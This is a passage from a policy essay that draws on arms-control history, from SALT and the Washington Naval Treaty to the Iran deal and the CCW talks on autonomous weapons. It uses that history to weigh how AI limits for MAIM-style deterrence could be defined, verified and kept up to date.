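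The commission had much less success in the 1980s. Reagan reported in 1987 that the Soviet Union had not taken corrective action on any SALT II violation his government had found. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the administration itself played down the commission during Reagan's first term. American agencies also disagreed about what they wanted from it. A covering memo in the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) describes the executive branch as "highly fractured" over the coming session. When Moscow proposed another way of dismantling submarine launchers, for example, the State Department wanted to negotiate, the Pentagon wanted to refuse and the arms control agency wanted to wait.

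The commission was best at clearing up misunderstandings and minor lapses. It could do little about the Krasnoyarsk radar, where the Soviet Union was knowingly defending a false account, and only a political decision in Moscow ended that dispute.

### Can rivals observe AI progress?

A similar commission for AI would need evidence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals will struggle to get it. They can see chips and data centers but not better algorithms, and the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed comparatively little computing power. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for a rival to understand it in time. Rivals would have to watch many laboratories, some spread over several sites. The spying that MAIM requires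 could itself cause a crisis, because an agent who can monitor a project can also steal from it.

Arnold fears two kinds of error. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage the effort. Or it might miss a new model design and respond too late.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines in advance, because governments can keep discussing how they would respond to particular developments and can add verification later.

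Their first point may be right, but it doesn't make a rival's progress any easier to see. The point about time is stronger, though it depends on the rival noticing when automated research begins. METR's study of Anthropic suggests this could be difficult, because the acceleration was clear only from internal company data. If each side is willing to show the other something, ongoing talks would help most with definitions, as the commission's record in the 1970s suggests.

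Evidence about AI may also be harder to show. Graybeal said that if American security was at stake, Washington could always "lay the pictures on the table," as it did during the Cuban missile crisis. A government that learned of a secret training run from an informant or a hacked computer could not prove its case without endangering the source.

### What each method could verify

Researchers have proposed several ways of verifying limits on computing power, most still at an early stage. Governments could register advanced chips when they leave the factory. A trusted server could also check a chip's approximate location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light.

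Inspectors could check a declared training run by rerunning parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each. The inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training in a secure facility and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 1 percent of the intervals, checking 300 would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one falsified interval (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). These checks could confirm that the developer had described the run honestly, but they couldn't reveal a second run on undeclared chips.

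| Definition | Least intrusive way to check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data center above a certain electrical capacity | National technical means | What the chips inside are doing |
| Site with more than a certain number of AI chips | Declarations, with inspectors counting a sample | Small undeclared sites |
| Training run above a certain number of FLOP | Declarations, with inspection of chip records and repeated samples | Work on undeclared chips |
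| Model above a certain test score | Tests by outsiders if the developer has released it, otherwise inspection | Whether the developer has hidden some abilities |
| Automated AI research without human approval | Inspection of records and interviews with staff | Whether the approvals meant anything |

Satellites can check the definitions furthest from the danger, but checking the last two, which are closest to it, would usually require access to a laboratory. The Soviet Union resisted far less intrusive inspections for decades, and AI companies have commercial secrets to protect as well as military ones.

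The two governments could prepare with a joint experiment like the one in 1988. Each would train a modest-sized model in front of the other's inspectors, who would compare the chip readings with an estimate based on the model's size and data. Both sides would learn, before either had accused the other, how far apart honest estimates can be. They could do this before ratifying anything, to avoid the delay in the test ban data.

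### How quickly a threshold ages

Suppose the two governments set a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and better algorithms continue to cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, the rate that MIRI's drafters use. After *t* years, a run of 10²⁶/3ᵗ FLOP will achieve what took 10²⁶ FLOP at signing. The last column of the table assumes 40 percent utilization.

| Years after signing | FLOP needed for the same ability | H100 chips needed to finish in 30 days |
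|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 98,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 33,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |

After two years, a project could reach the ability that alarmed the negotiators with about a ninth of the permitted computation. After four years, such a project would also be hard to find, since MIRI's drafters are unsure whether intelligence services could locate a site with 1,000 H100s. It is uncertain how fast the required computation will fall, but even if it only halved each year, the limit would be four times too high after two years.

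A threshold based on ability would not become easier to reach in this way, but AI systems could pass it before the agreement took effect. METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizons of leading models were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. At that pace, the time until they reach 100 hours is

3.6 × log₂(100/27) ≈ 6.8 months.

If the doubling time were six months instead, it would take about 11. The SALT II talks lasted from November 1972 to June 1979, or 79 months. At the current pace, that would allow about 22 doublings, an increase by a factor of about four million. This extrapolation is not a literal forecast, but it shows that negotiators could not start with today's models and work at the speed of SALT II.

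Negotiators could set the threshold further ahead, but allowing two years for talks at the current pace of AI progress would put it at about 2,700 hours, which is more than most people work in a year. Testers would then have to find tasks that long and time skilled people on them, so the threshold might be impossible to measure when the agreement took effect.

### Keeping the definitions up to date

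The ABM Treaty required a review every five years. The commission carried out the first in 1977, and the second, in 1982, changed nothing. The third stalled in August 1988 because of the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, according to Asia Times. A scheduled review obliges governments to meet, but a serious dispute can block it when the text most needs it.

An agreement could adjust its compute limit automatically, without waiting for a meeting. For example, it could cut the limit to a third every year to match the expected improvement in algorithms. But errors in that estimate compound. After five years, the limit would have fallen by a factor of 243. If the computation needed for a given capability had only halved each year, the limit should have fallen by a factor of only 32, so it would be almost eight times stricter than the parties intended. If the computation needed had fallen to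 a quarter each year, the limit would be about four times too loose.

A technical committee could correct such errors if the governments delegated enough power to it. For example, the START treaty text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor has a formula for the minimum number of warheads to attribute to certain new missiles, but leaves the treaty's joint commission to agree on whether the formula applies to a "fundamentally new design." A Department of Defense document shows that START's parties also worked out practical details, such as how inspectors should measure the covers that Russia placed over SS-25 warheads.

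Such committees need both sides to attend and agree. Russia suspended inspections under New START in August 2022. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Don't Trust and Don't Verify* described a meeting of the treaty's commission, due in Cairo later that year, as a chance to settle the matter. Russia postponed the meeting, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty.

Expiry dates force governments to renegotiate an agreement or lose it. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the Interim Agreement of 1972 after it expired because they were still negotiating SALT II. SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985, and Reagan mentioned this when he stopped observing it. An expiry date therefore works well when both sides want a successor agreement, but makes it easy for a reluctant government to leave when they don't.

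The next table compares these remedies for a compute limit, assuming that algorithms improve threefold each year.

| Remedy | How far the limit falls behind before it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review every five years | 243 times | A dispute can block the review |
| Automatic cut once a year | 3 times | Errors in the assumed rate accumulate |
| Committee that meets twice a year | 1.7 times | Either side can refuse to agree |
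| Expiry after two years | 9 times | No limit remains if talks fail |

Negotiators could combine automatic cuts to the limit with a committee that may change their rate, but they would have to decide what happens when the committee can't agree. If the old limit stays in place, it becomes looser every month, and the side that wants more freedom gains by refusing to agree. If the automatic cuts continue, the side with more to lose from a strict limit has a reason to compromise.

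## Whether agreed definitions deter or license what lies below them

Every definition of a prohibited activity also shows what a government may still do. Advocates of shared definitions expect them to make threats more credible and mistakes rarer, because both sides know what will provoke a response. Skeptics expect them to license activity that falls just outside the definition, because each side learns how far it can go and such activity begins to look legitimate.

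If an agreed definition deters states from crossing the line it draws, they should give up things above the line that they would otherwise have built. That claim fails if they cross the line anyway, or if they give up only what they never wanted. If the definition licenses activity just below the line, states should do more of it than they would have done without the definition, and should cite the definition in their defense. That claim fails if the activity was growing just as fast before states agreed on the definition.

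Whether definitions deter or license the activity below them, we would expect a cluster just below the limit, so finding one doesn't settle the question. In the earlier model with a known line at 80, every deterred rival stops just short of it. Some of the activity in such a cluster has come down from above the line, and some may have moved up from far below. Distinguishing the two requires estimating what each state would have done without a definition.

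### The 10,000-ton cruiser

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning huge warships that they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty limits each "capital ship," meaning a battleship or battle cruiser, to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and caps total replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire and 315,000 for Japan (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

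Navies measured tonnage in different ways, so the treaty introduced "standard displacement," the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. According to Naval Gazing (2018), the American delegates objected to the obvious alternative of including some of the fuel. American ships had few places to refuel and needed to carry more fuel, so counting it would have left them less weight for guns and armor.

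The Washington Naval Treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. Smaller ships did not count toward the tonnage totals, and each country could build as many cruisers as it liked, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes. Naval Gazing traces the cap to Britain's existing Hawkins-class cruisers, which displaced just under 10,000 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns.

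Navies then built to the cap. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) complains that the treaty had created a type of ship that no navy could do without, although European navies' war experience gave no reason to want one. It says the United States felt it needed such cruisers because they were "the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class" and because other countries had them.

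The same article gives evidence of what navies would have built without the treaty. Before it, they favored enormous battle cruisers and fast light cruisers with 6-inch guns, such as the American Omaha class of about 7,000 tons. They had given up on older heavy-gunned cruisers, which were too slow to catch the light cruisers and too weak to fight the battle cruisers. The treaty therefore seems to have led navies to build larger cruisers with heavier guns, as the license claim predicts. It probably doesn't explain all of the growth, since designers were already competing to build bigger light cruisers.

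The treaty also removed a great deal of tonnage. Arms Control Wonk (2012) reports that the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, a total of nearly 1.8 million tons. By the 1931 article's rough count, the world had about 70 treaty cruisers, or at most 700,000 tons. Even if all of them were built because of the treaty, it would have removed two and a half times as much tonnage as it added. That comparison overstates the treaty's effect, because the ships given up included old ones near the end of their service and new ones that legislatures might have refused to pay for. Arms Control Wonk is more critical, calling the ten-year "naval holiday" a fiction because the competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines.

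Negotiators tried to close the gaps in 1930, and navies found new ones. The 1922 definition of an aircraft carrier covered only ships above 10,000 tons, so Japan began a smaller one, the Ryujo, to escape the limit. The new definition, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, covers any carrier "whatever its displacement." The 1930 treaty also divided cruisers into heavy and light by whether their guns exceeded about 6 inches, and limited the tonnage of each kind. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the American limit for heavy cruisers as 180,000 tons. The United States and Japan responded with large "light" cruisers with fifteen guns of about 6 inches. Japan designed its ships so that it could later fit 8-inch guns, and fitted them after the treaties expired.

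### Warheads under the launcher freeze

The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze missile launchers but set no limit on the warheads each missile could carry. Between 1972 and 1979, the United States stayed at 1,710 missile launchers while its strategic warheads rose from roughly 5,700 to 9,200. Soviet strategic warheads rose from roughly 2,500 to 5,000 over the same period.

The timing suggests that the 1972 launcher freeze did not license the growth in warheads that followed. The United States began deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) in 1970 and planned to put them on about a thousand launchers. The Soviet SS-19, which also had MIRVs, was probably in development before the freeze too. Both arsenals would very likely have gained thousands of warheads without any agreement.

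The freeze probably prevented some growth. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union had added more than 200 land-based launchers a year, and each additional silo could later have held a missile with several warheads. A hundred more silos with SS-19s would have added 600 warheads.

American domestic politics provides better evidence that agreed limits can license what they allow. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird made his support for the 1972 agreements depend on money for new weapons that they allowed, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. He would have wanted these weapons anyway, but the agreements gave him an occasion to ask Congress for them. A government that accepts limits on AI might similarly have to promise its armed forces or its laboratories more of whatever remains legal.

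### Uranium at 60 percent

The NPT sets no limit on uranium enrichment, and "weapons grade," usually about 90 percent uranium-235, is an engineering convention. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 percent and stockpiling 300 kg of this material.

Iran had enriched uranium to almost 20 percent before the deal. It then kept to 3.67 percent until July 2019, more than a year after the United States withdrew. It returned to 20 percent in January 2021 and reached 60 percent that April. The agreed limit appears to have held while both sides kept the deal, but the definition was only part of the reason, since Iran also received sanctions relief and inspectors monitored its plants.

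The effort that remains after each level, measured in separative work units, shows the difference between the two lines more clearly. In the table, the leftover material is assumed to be depleted to the previous enrichment level, or to 0.3 percent when the plant starts with natural uranium.

| Starting material | Separative work needed to make 1 kg at 90 percent | Share of the work needed from natural uranium |
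|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7 percent | 193 units | 100 percent |
| 3.67 percent | 52 units | 27 percent |
| 20 percent | 10 units | 5 percent |
| 60 percent | 2 units | 1 percent |

A country that stops at 60 percent has therefore done nearly all of the enrichment work. A country at 3.67 percent has also done most of it, which is why the cap on the stockpile mattered. The 300 kg cap applied to the weight of a uranium compound, which contains about 200 kg of uranium. Further enrichment could have turned that into less than 7 kg of weapons-grade material, about a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity.

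Iran used a treaty's wording as a license when it defended its program by citing Article IV of the NPT, which affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It also said it needed 60 percent uranium to make medical isotopes. But no agreement had approved 60 percent the way the Washington treaty allowed 10,000-ton cruisers. Without the convention that 90 percent is weapons grade, Iran might have stopped at another level, but it would still have wanted material close enough to a bomb to bargain with. Stopping short of weapons grade did not protect it from the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025.

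### A ban on weapons with all five features

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes to ban "unacceptable" systems and regulate "acceptable" ones. It gives an unacceptable system five characteristics:

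1. It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

The paper proposes a ban on systems with all five characteristics. Each characteristic can be present or absent, which gives 32 combinations, and the ban would cover only one. An ordinary antipersonnel mine has all of them except the ability to learn, so the ban would not cover it. Nor would it cover a swarm of drones that chooses its own targets for an hour but obeys a signal to return.

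The paper adds that the characteristics "include but [are] not limited to" these five. Such wording usually broadens a list, but when a weapon must meet every item to be banned, each added item narrows the ban.

Gerald Mako argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China has drawn "a remarkably narrow line" and held to it through the talks of 2025. Lawfare warns that a ban this narrow could be merely symbolic and could implicitly legitimize autonomous weapons that lack one of the banned features. Armed forces also have little use for a weapon that they cannot stop and that attacks everyone, including their own soldiers. Banning it would therefore fail the test for deterrence, because states would give up something they never wanted.

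China argues in its working paper that any practical measure depends on an agreed definition, and that a broader discussion would produce more disagreement because the technology also has civilian uses. It points out that a reconnaissance drone can be highly autonomous without killing anyone, and that general bans could weaken legitimate defenses. Chinese delegates interviewed for *China's position on autonomous weapons* did not consider the country's definition narrow. They thought weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States.

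The working paper's model is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, and the protocol is a good argument for narrow bans. It prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and leaves other military lasers legal, but it also requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions against blinding people with those legal lasers.

China's "acceptable" category also requires that humans always control the weapon and be able to suspend it at any time, and that its use respect the laws of war. If binding, these conditions would restrict far more than the five-feature ban. But the paper lets each country choose its own measures, and some weapons fit neither category. For example, a system that nobody can stop but that reliably attacks only tanks falls outside the "unacceptable" category because it discriminates between targets, and outside the "acceptable" one because nobody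 can suspend it.

Seven European countries have proposed a simpler rule, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. They would outlaw lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. The ban would cover the unstoppable tank hunter and probably much else that China's definition leaves out, but a government could argue that a single human decision keeps a system from being "completely" outside human control.

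The choice between these lines is still open. On November 21, 2026, the CCW's 128 parties agreed in Geneva to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the text at about two in the morning called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions.

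Because the parties decide by consensus, any of them can insist on a narrow definition or block the result. The Lieber Institute article reports that China supports a binding instrument only "when the conditions are mature," and that these conditions include prior agreement on definitions. If the talks end with a five-feature ban and voluntary rules for everything else, it will be hard to answer the criticism that the ban legitimizes other weapons.

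### The debate over MAIM's red lines

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch, so a state can advance in small steps, as MIRI also warns. They add that governments regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data center as outrageous, so threatening to sabotage a rival would require them to change both views.

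A shared definition could help with the last problem, since a government that has agreed to call a project destabilizing can hardly present it as ordinary business. But it could also strengthen the existing view that projects outside the definition are ordinary business. Wildeford and Delaney do include agreement on red lines among the ways to make MAIM more stable.

Hendrycks and Khoja favor clear communication but not necessarily exact lines. They compare red lines with legal terms such as "reasonable," which constrain people without being precise, and consider tax law fragile partly because it avoids such terms. Their point about tax law is close to the license argument, because taxpayers can arrange their affairs to fall just outside an exact rule. But they reject terms like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human abilities) as too empty to guide a rival.

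Their main example is the American power grid. Generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the grid. But rivals may not have wanted to do so in peacetime, which weakens the example. American agencies have also found Chinese state hackers inside infrastructure networks, apparently preparing for a future conflict, so rivals act below vague thresholds too.

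Hendrycks and Khoja would welcome some activity below the line. They want states to threaten action against especially risky methods, such as fully automated AI research, so that a determined rival chooses safer ones. The Washington treaty produced the same kind of substitution when states moved money from battleships to cruisers. Whether a shift to safer AI methods helps depends on how much safer they are.

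MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The table adds what a shared definition could contribute to each.

| MIRI's condition | What a shared definition could contribute |
|---|---|
| A rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line | A great deal, if negotiators draw the line early enough |
| The deterring state can monitor the line | A great deal, if they count something visible or require declarations |
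| The deterring state can communicate the line clearly | A great deal |
| It is capable of carrying out its threat | Nothing |
| It is willing to carry out its threat | A little, because ignoring a breach of an agreed line is more embarrassing |
| The threatened cost exceeds what the rival would gain | Nothing |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Nothing |

A definition can therefore help meet the conditions about lines but can do little to meet the others. MIRI doubts in particular that sabotage could do more than delay a project. In the war games it describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI work, and both continued that work.

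MIRI also worries about the "breakout" distance between permitted activity and a decisive advantage. If an agreement lets AI systems write ordinary software autonomously, a state may need little time to turn them to AI research, just as uranium enriched to 60 percent needs little further work to reach weapons grade. MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, and accept the loss of some benefits of AI.

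An agreed definition could also solve a problem that MIRI finds in the original proposal. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but MIRI objects that a state cannot credibly threaten sabotage over a line that it needs inspections to monitor. If both sides accept declarations as part of the definition, neither has to use threats to obtain them.

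### Do AI companies build up to the line?

The compute thresholds in American and European law could provide a direct test, because if definitions license what lies below them, models should cluster just under the thresholds. Public figures are too rough to show such a cluster. Laboratories often keep their training compute secret, and outside estimates disagree so much that a real cluster just below 10²⁶ operations would appear spread across both sides of that threshold. A model can also fall below a threshold because its developer lacks chips or has found a method that needs less compute.

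The largest companies have little reason to stay below California's threshold. A single large training run already makes a company a frontier developer, so if it kept its next model smaller, it would avoid reporting on that model but would still have its other duties. Companies would have a much stronger reason to stay below a threshold if crossing it could lead to sabotage.

Chip companies have designed products to fall below a regulatory limit, although the United States set that limit alone. In October 2022, Washington restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with that speed cut from 600 to 400. The H800 followed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. Washington removed the connection-speed test a year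 after introducing it, which brought both chips under the restrictions.

Without the rule, Nvidia would presumably have sold China the faster chips, so the rule did reduce what Chinese laboratories could buy. But the chips it still allowed were sufficient to train one of the best models of the time. An agreed threshold for AI projects would give engineers on both sides the same kind of target, and neither government could change it without the other's consent.

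### What tips the balance

A limit on the compute used to train each model can shrink the largest projects without much reducing total compute. Suppose a state would otherwise train one model with 10²⁷ FLOP and ten with 2 × 10²⁵ each, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁷. Under a limit of 10²⁶ per model, it instead trains eleven models at the limit, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁷. Its largest model uses a tenth as much compute, but its total falls by only 8 percent.

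If one exceptionally capable model could give a state a decisive lead, this limit would succeed even though ten smaller models grew. If the lead came from the total amount of automated research, the limit would achieve very little. The launcher freeze had this weakness, because the danger depended on how many warheads the launchers could deliver. Negotiators who fear both possibilities would need to limit the total as well as the largest project.

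Agreements can also impose reporting or inspection duties on activity they permit. The Washington treaty required governments to tell each other the dimensions and building dates of new capital ships and aircraft carriers, but not of cruisers, so each navy could build more cruisers without notifying the others. Under the 2015 Iran deal, inspectors also checked uranium below the limit, so they could report the move above 3.67 percent almost at once. MIRI's draft agreement on AI would require reports on activity starting at a hundredth of the level it bans. Such duties give rivals warning and make it harder to treat everything below the limit as nobody else's concern. They also mean more inspections of projects that are probably harmless.

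According to Foster, the Soviets read the NPT as permitting whatever it did not prohibit. Some treaties are harder to read this way. The CCW's preamble includes a version of the Martens Clause, which holds that people remain protected by the principles of humanity and public conscience even where no specific rule applies. A state therefore cannot show that a weapon is lawful merely by pointing out that the CCW doesn't list it.

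An AI agreement could include a similar denial, but it would weaken the assurance a rival needs that stopping short of the line will protect it. Suppose a state gains 10 by crossing the line and 8 by stopping just short of it, and a strike would wipe out the gain and leave it with a loss of 10. If crossing carries a 30 percent chance of a strike, it is worth 4 on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10). Stopping short is worth 8 if it is safe, but only 2.6 if it also carries a 30 percent chance of a strike (0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 10). In that case, the state does better to cross. Iran was bombed in 2025 although it had not built a nuclear weapon, which suggests that stopping short may not protect a state.

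An agreement might state that leaving an activity legal does not imply approval and that either side may question any project, while both sides promise not to sabotage declared projects below the limit. That promise would need careful wording, because if it covered only projects below the limit, a government could read it as permission to attack those above.
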